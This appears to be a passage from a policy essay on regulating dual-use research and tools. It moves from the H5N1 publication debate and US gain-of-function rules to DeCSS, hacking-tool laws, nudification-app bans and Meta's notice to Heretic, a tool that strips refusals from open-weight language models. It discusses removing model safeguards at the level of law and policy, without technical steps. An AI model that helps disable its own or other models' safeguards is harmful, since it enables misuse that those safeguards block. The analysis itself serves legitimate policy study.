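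Both groups had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, and US and Dutch export controls then took effect. When the board met again in March 2012, the foreign experts attending could read the revised papers only because both governments had issued special licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies. Michael Imperiale, another microbiologist on the board, said officials had told the members that legal and security problems ruled out sharing with only some people, which seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

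The board also came to fear that secrecy would make other countries less cooperative, because they would see the United States as withholding information they needed for public health. On 30 December 2011 the WHO had warned that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for pandemic flu, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

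Vetted sharing might still have worked through an agency with a budget, a list of recognised flu laboratories and export licences arranged in advance. But nobody had set this up by the time the two papers were finished. Anyone who proposes vetted access in AI will also have to find an organisation willing to do the vetting.

### The vote in March 2012

Pressure for full publication had grown by then. At the end of a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter supporting it. A few days later the US government asked the board to reconsider revised versions of both papers, which contained more information about how the altered viruses behaved.

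NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone cause harm soon, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and easily spread. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus might be as deadly as the original, called his paper "immediately and directly enabling", and doubted that health authorities could make much use of it in the near future.

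Both groups applied much the same test. The board favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a serious near-term risk, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. The form of a publication matters under this test because people can usually misuse a finished tool more directly than a description. The majority still did not want Fouchier to add anything that would let a reader make a virus both highly dangerous and easily spread.

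It is hard to tell how much the failure of the sharing scheme influenced the vote. Berns thought it was an important reason for the reversal. Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained in a letter about the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, denied trying to steer the decision, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). The new data probably made publication look safer, but any member who still preferred to share the methods privately no longer had that option. The vote is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that experts thought the methods should be published.

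*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government kept its export controls after the Americans had lifted theirs. In April he said this was why he had not yet sent *Science* his revised paper, although he and his lawyers believed the work was exempt as basic research. *Science* published it on 22 June. Both papers had changed since the previous autumn but included their methods.

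### Judging research before it starts

The board thought it was a mistake to leave these decisions until "a manuscript is ready for publication". By then the altered virus exists, and the researchers and the journal's editors and reviewers know how to make it. US policy has since focused on earlier stages.

| Date | Policy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First government-wide policy on dual-use biology | Funding agencies had to review their research regularly and find ways to reduce the risks |
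| 2014 | Policy on institutional oversight | Universities and other institutions took on part of the review |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Officials reviewed certain proposed experiments before deciding whether to fund them |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Merged and replaced the three earlier ones, with a start date of 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy |
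| 20 July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bans federal funding for such research and requires outside review of borderline projects |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, as both flu groups had done. The White House issued its order one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, after institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy. Until one appeared, it was unclear whether the older policies still applied (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The replacement came more than ten months late.

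The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven broad ways and could seriously harm society. If a project might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

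The policy's provisions on publication are mostly suggestions. It encourages journals to consider special procedures for such research, and editors to consider a stricter review than usual. However, before researchers get any money, they must submit a plan for reducing risks, which can include warning journals in advance and managing how they share information. A scientist may therefore accept limits on publication before doing the first experiment.

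Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date. Agencies had until 17 November to issue their guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, showed no such guidance from NIH. Research that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency's own requirements are in place, so the suspension that began in 2025 still applies to those scientists.

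Some infectious disease experts fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules worry that its vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The government replaced a list of specified research with a broader judgement of risk. That may cover experiments nobody thought to list, but it also leaves cautious scientists less sure what is allowed.

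All these policies depend mainly on control of funding, which is effective because experiments with dangerous viruses need expensive laboratories. Institutions that receive no federal money are encouraged, but not required, to follow the 2026 policy. Similar conditions on AI grants would restrain papers more than tools, because they could cover some academic papers but not the work of a programmer like Weidmann, who could write a removal tool without a grant.

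The 2026 policy also permits purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government considers a concern. A federally funded scientist who proposes to make one of those agents in a laboratory is subject to the restrictions. This distinction makes sense only if turning a design into an organism remains difficult.

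### The tacit-knowledge argument

One reason to think it does is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. A paper describes what the researchers did when the experiment worked. It rarely explains how to recognise that a step is going wrong or how to fix it, which people usually learn by working beside someone who already knows.

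Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study biological weapons, have applied this idea to security. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel argued that American assessments of the threat gave too much weight to materials and published information, and too little to practical skill and the social setting in which people acquire it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even governments with money and trained scientists struggled to produce working weapons, and that success depended heavily on experienced teams and on managers who let them share what they learned.

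*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* makes a similar point about a paper on making horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Methods sections generally describe what researchers did instead of giving a step-by-step recipe, so the paper might help experienced people but would be much less useful to others. Fouchier also cited difficulty in defending his work, saying that terrorists had "much, much easier" options than altering H5N1.

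The need for tacit knowledge is good reason to doubt that a paper would turn a novice into a bioweapon maker, but it is less reassuring about experts. Both flu groups had used well-known techniques, according to the board, so other virologists probably had much of the necessary skill already. They lacked the result, which is easy to write down and could spare them a long search. The need for tacit knowledge also doesn't prevent accidents in competent laboratories that repeat an experiment for good reasons. And the barrier may be shrinking, since Gottron and Shea noted in 2012 that advances in technology were making biological experiments easier to reproduce.

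### Skill in software and in the laboratory

Programmers have tacit knowledge too. Someone writing a removal tool has to learn by trial and error which choices remove a model's refusals without ruining its other abilities. But once the tool works, it applies those choices for every user, and copying it is free. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about a paper on removing refusals, at least if the paper comes without working code, but it gives almost no reassurance about a packaged tool.

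Laboratory skill is much harder to copy. Each person needs equipment, materials and practice, and every failed attempt takes time and money. Someone who uses a removal tool to make a model answer questions about a pathogen still has only text. In the formula for added misuse, c, the chance of completing the remaining steps, therefore stays low for a biological weapon, though not for an abusive story.

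An altered model might still raise c by coaching its user through mistakes, as an experienced colleague would. Researchers have begun to test how much AI help improves novices' laboratory work. For now, the difference is a reason to judge a removal tool by which harms its users could complete, since it could help a great deal with one and very little with another.

Biology does have products that spare people some of the skilled work. Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make it on the spot. NIH issued rules on 13 November 2026 that will require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The requirement will apply to DNA by 13 July 2027 and to the machines by 11 October 2027.

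These rules are mandatory, while the government's advice to journals is not, so US policy already treats some products that replace skill more strictly than papers. But the government can do this because a DNA company handles every order and can refuse suspicious ones. A hosted AI service could do the same with requests, but someone who publishes a removal tool cannot.

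## DeCSS and nudification apps: laws against distributing a tool

Funding rules have little effect on a programmer who doesn't need a grant, but a government can also ban distribution of certain tools, whoever wrote them. The United States did this in 1998 for tools that defeat copy protection. In 2001, in a case about a DVD program, a federal appeals court explained why the law may treat a program differently from a description of how it works.

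### The program that unlocked DVDs

In 1997 film studios began releasing DVDs protected by an encryption system called CSS. They licensed the decryption keys to makers of DVD players, who had to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen seems to have wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, and he used the keys in a program called DeCSS. The program produced an unencrypted copy of a film that people could play, copy or send over the internet. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), described its interface as fairly user-friendly.

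That November Eric Corley, publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, wrote about DeCSS on the magazine's website and posted the program with the article. He said leaving it out would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture." Eight studios sued him in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

The DMCA treats breaking a digital lock and supplying the means to break it as separate offences. Nobody may offer the public a technology for getting past an access control if it meets any one of three conditions:

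- It is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" the control.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
- The supplier knowingly markets it for that use.

Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, found that DeCSS met the first condition. He considered it irrelevant that Johansen might have wanted a Linux player, or that some people needed DeCSS to make lawful use of film extracts. Under this test, a tool designed to bypass an access control is illegal to supply even if its users have good reasons to use it.

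Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy. He reasoned that once a program that bypasses a protection is on the internet, somebody will use it, and that everyone who receives it can pass on perfect copies of both the program and the films. The evidence that Heretic has increased harm is also indirect.

### Code as speech and code as a device

Corley appealed, arguing that code is speech and that the US Constitution therefore protects it. The court agreed that code is speech. It reasoned that a recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven, and that programmers explain ideas to one another in code much as musicians use notes. The judges thought that protecting only descriptions of code would hamper discussion among computer scientists.

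On 28 November 2001 the judges nevertheless upheld the ban, because a program also carries out a task when run. A recipe or blueprint achieves nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and does the work. With a program, the human contribution can be "as limited and instantaneous as a single click of a mouse." The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. The government may restrict the key because it opens doors, even though this also restricts the slogan.

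This distinction determined how strong a justification the government needed. A restriction aimed at what somebody is saying must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, while one aimed at what a program does needs only to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government could have punished only the people who pirated films, but the easier test didn't require it to choose the mildest remedy. The judges added that Corley had suggested no way to publish the informative part of DeCSS without also giving everyone a working copy.

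The court was in effect describing the skill barrier, and its reasoning is a serious argument for treating a removal tool more strictly than a paper. However, research code works too, so a ban based on function could cover both Heretic and the code that Arditi and colleagues released with their 2024 paper. AI coding agents are also making the court's contrast between code and a blueprint less clear. Corley did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

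### The copies the order could not reach

Corley's website was one of hundreds that posted DeCSS around the end of 1999. The studios sent many of them letters demanding that they remove it, and some refused. When a preliminary order made Corley take down his copy, he kept his links to other copies and urged more sites to post it, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". The permanent order banned the links as well.

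Opponents also published the method in forms that made the ban look absurd, including a long haiku and a T-shirt. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected them in an online gallery. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003, ruling that he was entitled to watch DVDs he had bought.

Kaplan knew that DeCSS was still widely available but hoped his decision would deter other people. Removing one copy among hundreds changed almost nothing, so his argument better supports a general rule for future programs than a ban on an already famous removal tool.

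### Felten's paper

The same law nearly kept a paper from being published. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, invited the public to try to defeat its protections for digital music. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up the challenge and planned to present its findings at a workshop in April 2001. According to the researchers' court filing, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001), the recording industry threatened to sue them unless they drastically changed the paper. The computing society ACM reported that the workshop's programme committee and its members' employers were also threatened. The researchers withdrew the paper.

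In June they asked a federal court to declare that they could publish. They presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington, before any court had ruled. IT World Canada reported that the paper described in technical detail how to disable the protections. It also reported that Felten called the event only a partial victory because he expected the industry to keep trying. A judge dismissed the researchers' suit in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* noted that the dispute produced no definitive court interpretation of the law.

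Felten's team published about four months late, while Corley never got permission to post DeCSS. These outcomes fit the distinction between speech and function, but it did not protect the researchers in time to prevent the delay. The DMCA contains an exception for encryption research, but a vague rule can still deter a paper because a university or conference may not want to pay for a lawsuit it would probably win. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for removal tools should therefore exempt papers explicitly rather than rely on courts to do it later.

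### How hacking-tool laws define the offence

Laws on hacking tools usually cover only tools meant for committing a crime, which is a narrower category than tools that defeat a protection. The most influential is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that more than 70 countries have joined. Article 6 requires members to outlaw distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into a computer, if the distributor intends it to be used for such an offence.

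Liability under the article therefore depends on both the program's design and the supplier's intent. The article excludes programs that people supply for purposes other than committing an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system." Countries may also opt out of most of the article, including its rules on programs, but they must still apply it to the sale or distribution of stolen passwords.

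Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, depends on the supplier's state of mind. It makes it an offence to make or supply a program "intending it to be used to commit" a computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. Security testers objected strongly to the second offence, because anyone who publishes a popular tool can expect some users to misuse it. Read literally, it might have covered the people who maintain Metasploit.

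Under their guidance, British prosecutors consider whether the tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users, which reduces the danger. But guidance is weaker protection than an exemption, and the section itself has no exemption for testing. A new program by an unknown author would also do worse under these criteria than an established one that does the same thing.

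Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. A manager at a security company and a computer science professor were among those who challenged it, fearing that it would criminalise their ordinary work. In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because it found that the law, properly read, did not put them at risk.

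The court held that a program is covered only if its developer wrote or modified it intending it to be used for these crimes. That intention must also be visible, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. A program isn't covered just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Testers may acquire real malware to check a client's defences, because they are not preparing a crime. The complainants formally lost, but the ruling gave them most of the protection they wanted.

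### DeepNude

DeepNude's purpose was much more clearly harmful. The program went on sale in June 2019 and turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. A free version put a large watermark on the result, and a $50 version replaced it with a small stamp that users could easily remove. The anonymous developer withdrew the program a few days later, after Vice wrote about it, and said too many people were likely to misuse it.

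By then other people had copies. Some modified the program and shared it, and GitHub removed several versions that July. In 2020 the security company Sensity found a bot on the messaging service Telegram, apparently built on DeepNude's code, whose users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. As with DeCSS, withdrawing the original did little once copies were circulating. But the bot was easier to use than the program, since people needed only a phone and a photograph, so some of its users would probably never have installed DeepNude.

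### Britain's offences for images, makers and tools

British lawmakers outlawed the harmful act first and supplying the tool later. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate images without consent, including fakes. A 2025 law made it an offence to make such fakes of adults or ask someone else to make them, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The Crime and Policing Act then extended liability to people who supply the means of making them. It became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

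Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images." The maximum sentence is three years. A court decides whether a tool is for that use by asking what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances, which presumably include its design and marketing. A developer's private intentions therefore matter less than under section 3A.

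The defendant can avoid conviction by proving they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. There are also defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the media regulator, Ofcom, but none for independent research or testing. A laboratory that built a generator to test detection software would therefore have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence. It could probably do so if it gave the program only to people it had checked, but this would be much harder for someone who put the same program on a public website.

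Hosting companies aren't liable if they didn't know that a user had uploaded such a generator and they remove it promptly after finding out. GitHub tolerates dual-use code, but that would be no defence if it knowingly kept such a generator up.

The Act doesn't follow the American distinction between speech and function. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form" as well as a program, and it only has to facilitate creating an image. Read literally, the offence could cover an online guide. It isn't yet clear whether prosecutors will use it that way, and a scientific paper would be an unlikely target, because a reasonable person would usually see another purpose in it.

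A second offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse, or for facilitating their creation. Even possessing such a generator is an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. People who possess or supply one have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The offence had not come into force by July 2026.

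The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the law is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act also lets ministers permit approved organisations to possess such generators for testing. This is effectively gated release by law, with the government vetting the organisations.

For this harm, Britain also restricts written instructions, a rare case of one country punishing both the description and the tool. Possessing a manual on sexually abusing children was already an offence, and the Act extends this to instructions for making AI images of abuse. The tool is punished more heavily, with a maximum sentence of five years for a generator and three for a manual.

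### The EU's ban and the American approach

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

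A provider breaks the rule if generating the material is the system's "intended purpose". A provider also breaks it if generating the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

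The law firm Paul Weiss pointed out in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the second situation extends the ban to general-purpose systems. It could affect many of them. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported that in a watchdog's test, 7 of the 9 top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Asking about safeguards avoids having to prove a developer's intent, but it leaves much to later judgement. The Commission is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

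The EU's text also covers testing more explicitly than section 99 does. For the ban on child abuse material, it recognises legitimate evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) where national law allows a defence. It has no equivalent passage for intimate images of adults.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but there are reasons to expect enforcement to be difficult. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, and pages for 22 members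 that linked to tools for making such images. They concluded that most of the harm is on small sites that are often based outside Europe. They want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment companies and hosts to share responsibility.

The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main American federal law in this area, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't ban making or supplying nudification apps. It therefore doesn't restrict general-purpose software, but victims have to find the images before they can ask for their removal.

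### Which tests would reach a removal tool

None of these laws mentions tools that remove refusals, but lawmakers could copy any of their tests. The table outlines how each test would apply to a general removal tool such as Heretic, which has lawful uses and whose author doesn't advertise it for crime.

| Test | Example | Would it reach a general removal tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to defeat a protection | DMCA | Yes, if the protection in question were a model's refusals |
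| Designed mainly for crime | Budapest Convention, Germany's section 202c | Probably not |
| Marketed for a forbidden use | DMCA | Only if its author advertised it that way |
| Supplier believes criminal use is likely | Britain's section 3A | Possibly, for computer crime |
| Supplier intends criminal use | Britain's section 3A | Rarely |
| A reasonable person would think it is for a forbidden use | Britain's section 99 | Probably not |
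| Forbidden output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | EU AI Act | Not the tool itself, but perhaps an altered image model |

Whether a law covers Heretic depends mostly on how it describes the forbidden purpose. A law against tools for getting past safeguards would plainly cover it, and its author's arguments about intellectual freedom would matter as little as Johansen's wish to use Linux. Heretic would be legal under a law against tools for committing crimes, because it has lawful uses. A law modelled on the DMCA would therefore cover Heretic, but it would also cover the code that researchers use to study refusals unless lawmakers exempted them.

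The DMCA itself probably doesn't apply. It protects measures that control access to copyrighted works or prevent copying. A trained refusal does neither for an open-weight model, since anyone can already download every parameter. A company might still object under its licence, but that is a different kind of claim.

Tests based on marketing or intent would reach very few people who publish removal tools. A developer who intends harm can describe the tool blandly, and one who is indifferent to harm has no criminal intent. These tests are better suited to a seller who names a model after the crime it helps commit. Section 3A's belief test goes further, because the developer of a popular removal tool might well expect some users to write malware with the altered models. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer believed the tool itself was likely to assist a computer crime, and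 the same reasoning would put developers of ordinary testing tools at legal risk.

The newest tests are the most useful model because they depend on what the supplier did to prevent a specific harm. A programmer could try to satisfy such a test by making a tool that leaves refusals about child abuse in place. Other people could delete that restriction from an open-source program, but British law requires only reasonable steps. The programmer would find it harder to justify a tool that removed every refusal when most of its lawful users needed only some of them removed.

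However, the laws on images would not cover much of what worried Alice and the Financial Times, because the altered models they tested produced text.

The EU's wording may also put pressure on companies that release image models, because it makes them responsible for outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification". If an easy tool can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, a regulator might decide that the change isn't significant and that the original developer should have expected it. Under the regulation, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer releases the system, including whether the release is open source. Even so, a packaged tool could increase a developer's legal risk in a way that a paper describing the same weakness would not.

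### The request for an AI research exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Researchers and security groups asked for an exemption to bypass the safeguards of generative AI systems to look for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected the request on the Office's advice.

The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the DMCA was not the main obstacle. The researchers mostly feared that companies would close their accounts for breaking the terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law could not prevent. The Office's refusal to grant the exemption is therefore weak evidence of how the government views tools that defeat AI safeguards. It also concerned AI systems that companies run for their customers more than models people had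 downloaded.

Even a successful request would have protected only people who circumvented a protection, because the DMCA does not allow these exemptions for supplying the means. A researcher could have been exempt when testing a system, while a colleague who published the testing program would not have been. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

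## Meta's notice to the Heretic project: what licences can restrict

A company that owns a model can object to altered versions of it under copyright law or the model's licence, even where no law mentions removal tools. Meta did so in May 2026, when it sent the Heretic project a legal notice about altered versions of its Llama models. The project took those models down but kept offering the program that made them.

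### What the notice achieved

A company acting for Meta sent the notice by email. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reported that the project removed the Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. Weidmann, who signed the project's reply as "Chief Heretic", called this "recanting". AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reported that the project also mocked Llama for trailing 168 models from 23 competitors in a public ranking. The project promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity."

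Neither Techyon nor AI-RADAR reported which legal claim Meta made, and neither mentioned any objection to the program itself. Meta had a much better case against the altered Llama models than against the program. An altered Llama consists almost entirely of Meta's work, so anyone who uploads one is distributing that work and needs Meta's permission. Heretic contains none of Llama, and its users download the model themselves.

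The removal probably did little to reduce the supply of altered Llama models. The project could delete only its own copies, and anyone with Heretic could make a replacement within minutes.

Meta's notice also gave the Heretic Project a reason to make its program harder to suppress. The project opened a read-only copy of the code on Codeberg, a German hosting site, and in a post from about the same time it graded its dependence on individual companies. It gave the worst grade to its access to models, because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, with a few copies on a Chinese site. The program was much easier to protect, since each release takes up only 200 to 300 kilobytes. The project soon put its releases on a file-sharing network that no single company runs.

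The post also listed as a weakness that only Weidmann could change the official code. He wanted to bring in other maintainers but worried about quality and security. It isn't clear whether he had added any before he died in November.

### The 2023 notice against a download script

Meta had used copyright against a program once before. In early 2023 it gave the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Somebody leaked the weights on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced the model, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A programmer then published a script on GitHub that downloaded the leaked weights.

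On 20 March 2023, OpSec Online complained to GitHub on Meta's behalf. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) accused the site of hosting Llama or "facilitating the downloading" of it. OpSec said it had looked at a sample of the script's forks and believed most or all of them infringed too. GitHub therefore acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

GitHub had a strong incentive to comply. The DMCA generally protects a host from damages if it promptly removes material after a copyright notice. This protection is in a different part of the law from the one that banned DeCSS. The person who posted the material can object afterwards. A company can therefore get a program taken down within days, without first persuading a judge.

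The same approach would be harder to justify against Heretic. The script existed to fetch weights that Meta had not released to the public, so almost everyone who used it was making an unauthorised copy. Heretic works on models from many companies, most of which let anyone download and modify them. Meta would have to argue that Weidmann was responsible for what some users did with one family of models.

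The 2023 case shows that forks on GitHub offer little protection against a takedown, because a single successful notice could remove every fork of Heretic there along with the original. One participant in the project's discussion warned Weidmann about this. Copies on other sites and on people's own computers would survive.

Hugging Face handled a complaint about the first Llama more publicly. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero announced that Meta wanted Hugging Face to take down a hosted app, and asked Meta and the app's owner to explain their positions in public. Publishing complaints lets outsiders see whether a company objects to copying or to something else. With the 2026 notice, people have had to rely mostly on the project's account.

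### Why an open-source licence cannot forbid harm

A licence is the owner's permission to do things that copyright would otherwise prohibit, such as copying a program or distributing a modified version. The owner can attach conditions to this permission, but can't call the program open source if it comes with certain conditions.

The usual standard for open-source licences is the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained since 1998. Under clause 5, a licence must not discriminate against persons or groups. Under clause 6, it must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. A licence that let everyone except weapons makers use a program would fail both clauses, even if the exception were sensible.

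One practical reason for such a strict rule is that a modern program may combine hundreds of components by different authors. If each author could add a list of forbidden uses, a company would have to check hundreds of lists before shipping the program, and some would conflict.

There is also a political reason. When the Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejected the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025, it objected that the licence gives Meta powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through legislation, according to Slashdot's *FSF*. This resembles Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what is acceptable. The objection is stronger against broad bans on lawful activity than against a ban on helping with crimes, which elected governments have already outlawed.

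Heretic's own licence is the FSF's GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Anyone who distributes a modified version of an AGPL program, or lets the public use one over a network, must provide its source code under the same licence. The licence does not limit what people use the program for, and it affirms their "unlimited permission to run" an unmodified copy.

These conditions cover the program but don't normally cover what it produces. A company that ran a modified Heretic as an online service would have to share its changes with its customers. If it used Heretic privately and sold only the altered models, it wouldn't have to share the code with anyone.

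AGPL authors sometimes enforce their rights, but over matters such as credit. dbzer0's *AI Horde’s AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky* describes one such dispute. Its author had removed copyright and licence notices from some files in an AI program, and another programmer responded by demanding that the host take down the whole project. Weidmann could have made a similar demand of someone who stripped his name from Heretic, but not of someone who used the tool to plan a poisoning.

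Weidmann could have chosen a licence that banned harmful uses and given up the open-source label. Copyright in Heretic belongs to him and other contributors, according to the Heretic Project, so to change the licence later he would have had to get their agreement or replace their code. People who already had a copy could have kept using and sharing it under the AGPL. Copyright protects a program's text but not its method, so another programmer could have written a new tool from the published research.

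### Licences that restrict how people use a model

Model developers have been more willing than programmers to restrict how their work is used. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which became well known in 2022 through the BLOOM language model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, allow free copying and modification but forbid certain uses. The Stable Diffusion version forbids using the model to exploit minors, spread false information to harm people or give medical advice, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

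Someone breaks that licence by using an altered model for one of the listed purposes, not merely by removing a safeguard. This is close to how most criminal law works, and it leaves researchers free to study safeguards. To enforce the licence, though, the owner has to find out what people are doing on their own computers.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* makes a separate acceptable use policy part of the contract, so breaking the policy breaks the licence. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has banned removing the model's safety measures or helping anyone else remove them. If a licensee breaks the policy, Meta can end the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the model and delete it. The Llama 4 policy, part of the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, also prohibits using the model with other tools designed for unlawful or harmful conduct, and requires licensees to tell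 their users about known dangers.

Meta may not have needed any of these clauses to act against the Heretic project. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama to start its name with "Llama" and include a copyright notice. An uploader who omits either has broken the licence, regardless of what the model can do.

| Licence | Example | Main conditions | Does removing refusals break it? |
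|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive open source, such as Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer, Meta's 2026 open-weight model | Keep the notices | No |
| AGPL | Heretic itself | Share the source code of modified versions | No, it sets no limits on use |
| RAIL | Stable Diffusion | Avoid the listed uses and pass the list on | Not by itself |
| Llama licence, from version 3.2 | Llama 3.3 | Follow Meta's policy, keep the notices and use the Llama name | Yes |

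The ban on helping others might even apply to the author of a removal tool. Weidmann's project had distributed altered Llama models, so he had presumably accepted Meta's licence, and Meta could argue that publishing Heretic broke it. Meta does not appear to have tried this. A programmer could avoid the problem by never downloading Llama and testing the tool only on other companies' models, since the licence binds only people who have accepted it.

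Restrictions this broad also affect people with good reasons to alter a model. A laboratory that wants to study how refusals work in Llama 3.3 would seem to need Meta's consent. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and government agencies to write in if its licence prohibits their plans, and promises to consider each request individually. The developer therefore decides who may study the weaknesses of its own product. A researcher who expects findings that would embarrass Meta might reasonably prefer to study a different model.

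Some developers restrict even more. Bainbridge (2025), in *comments from Jamie Bainbridge*, pointed out to Debian's developers that LG's licence for its EXAONE models bans all commercial use and claims ownership of every derivative and even of the text that users generate. Meta doesn't grant people and companies based in the EU the usual rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accuses Meta of "open washing", or describing a restricted product as open. That criticism is correct under the Open Source Definition, but it doesn't establish whether the restrictions prevent harm.

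### Whether people keep to the terms

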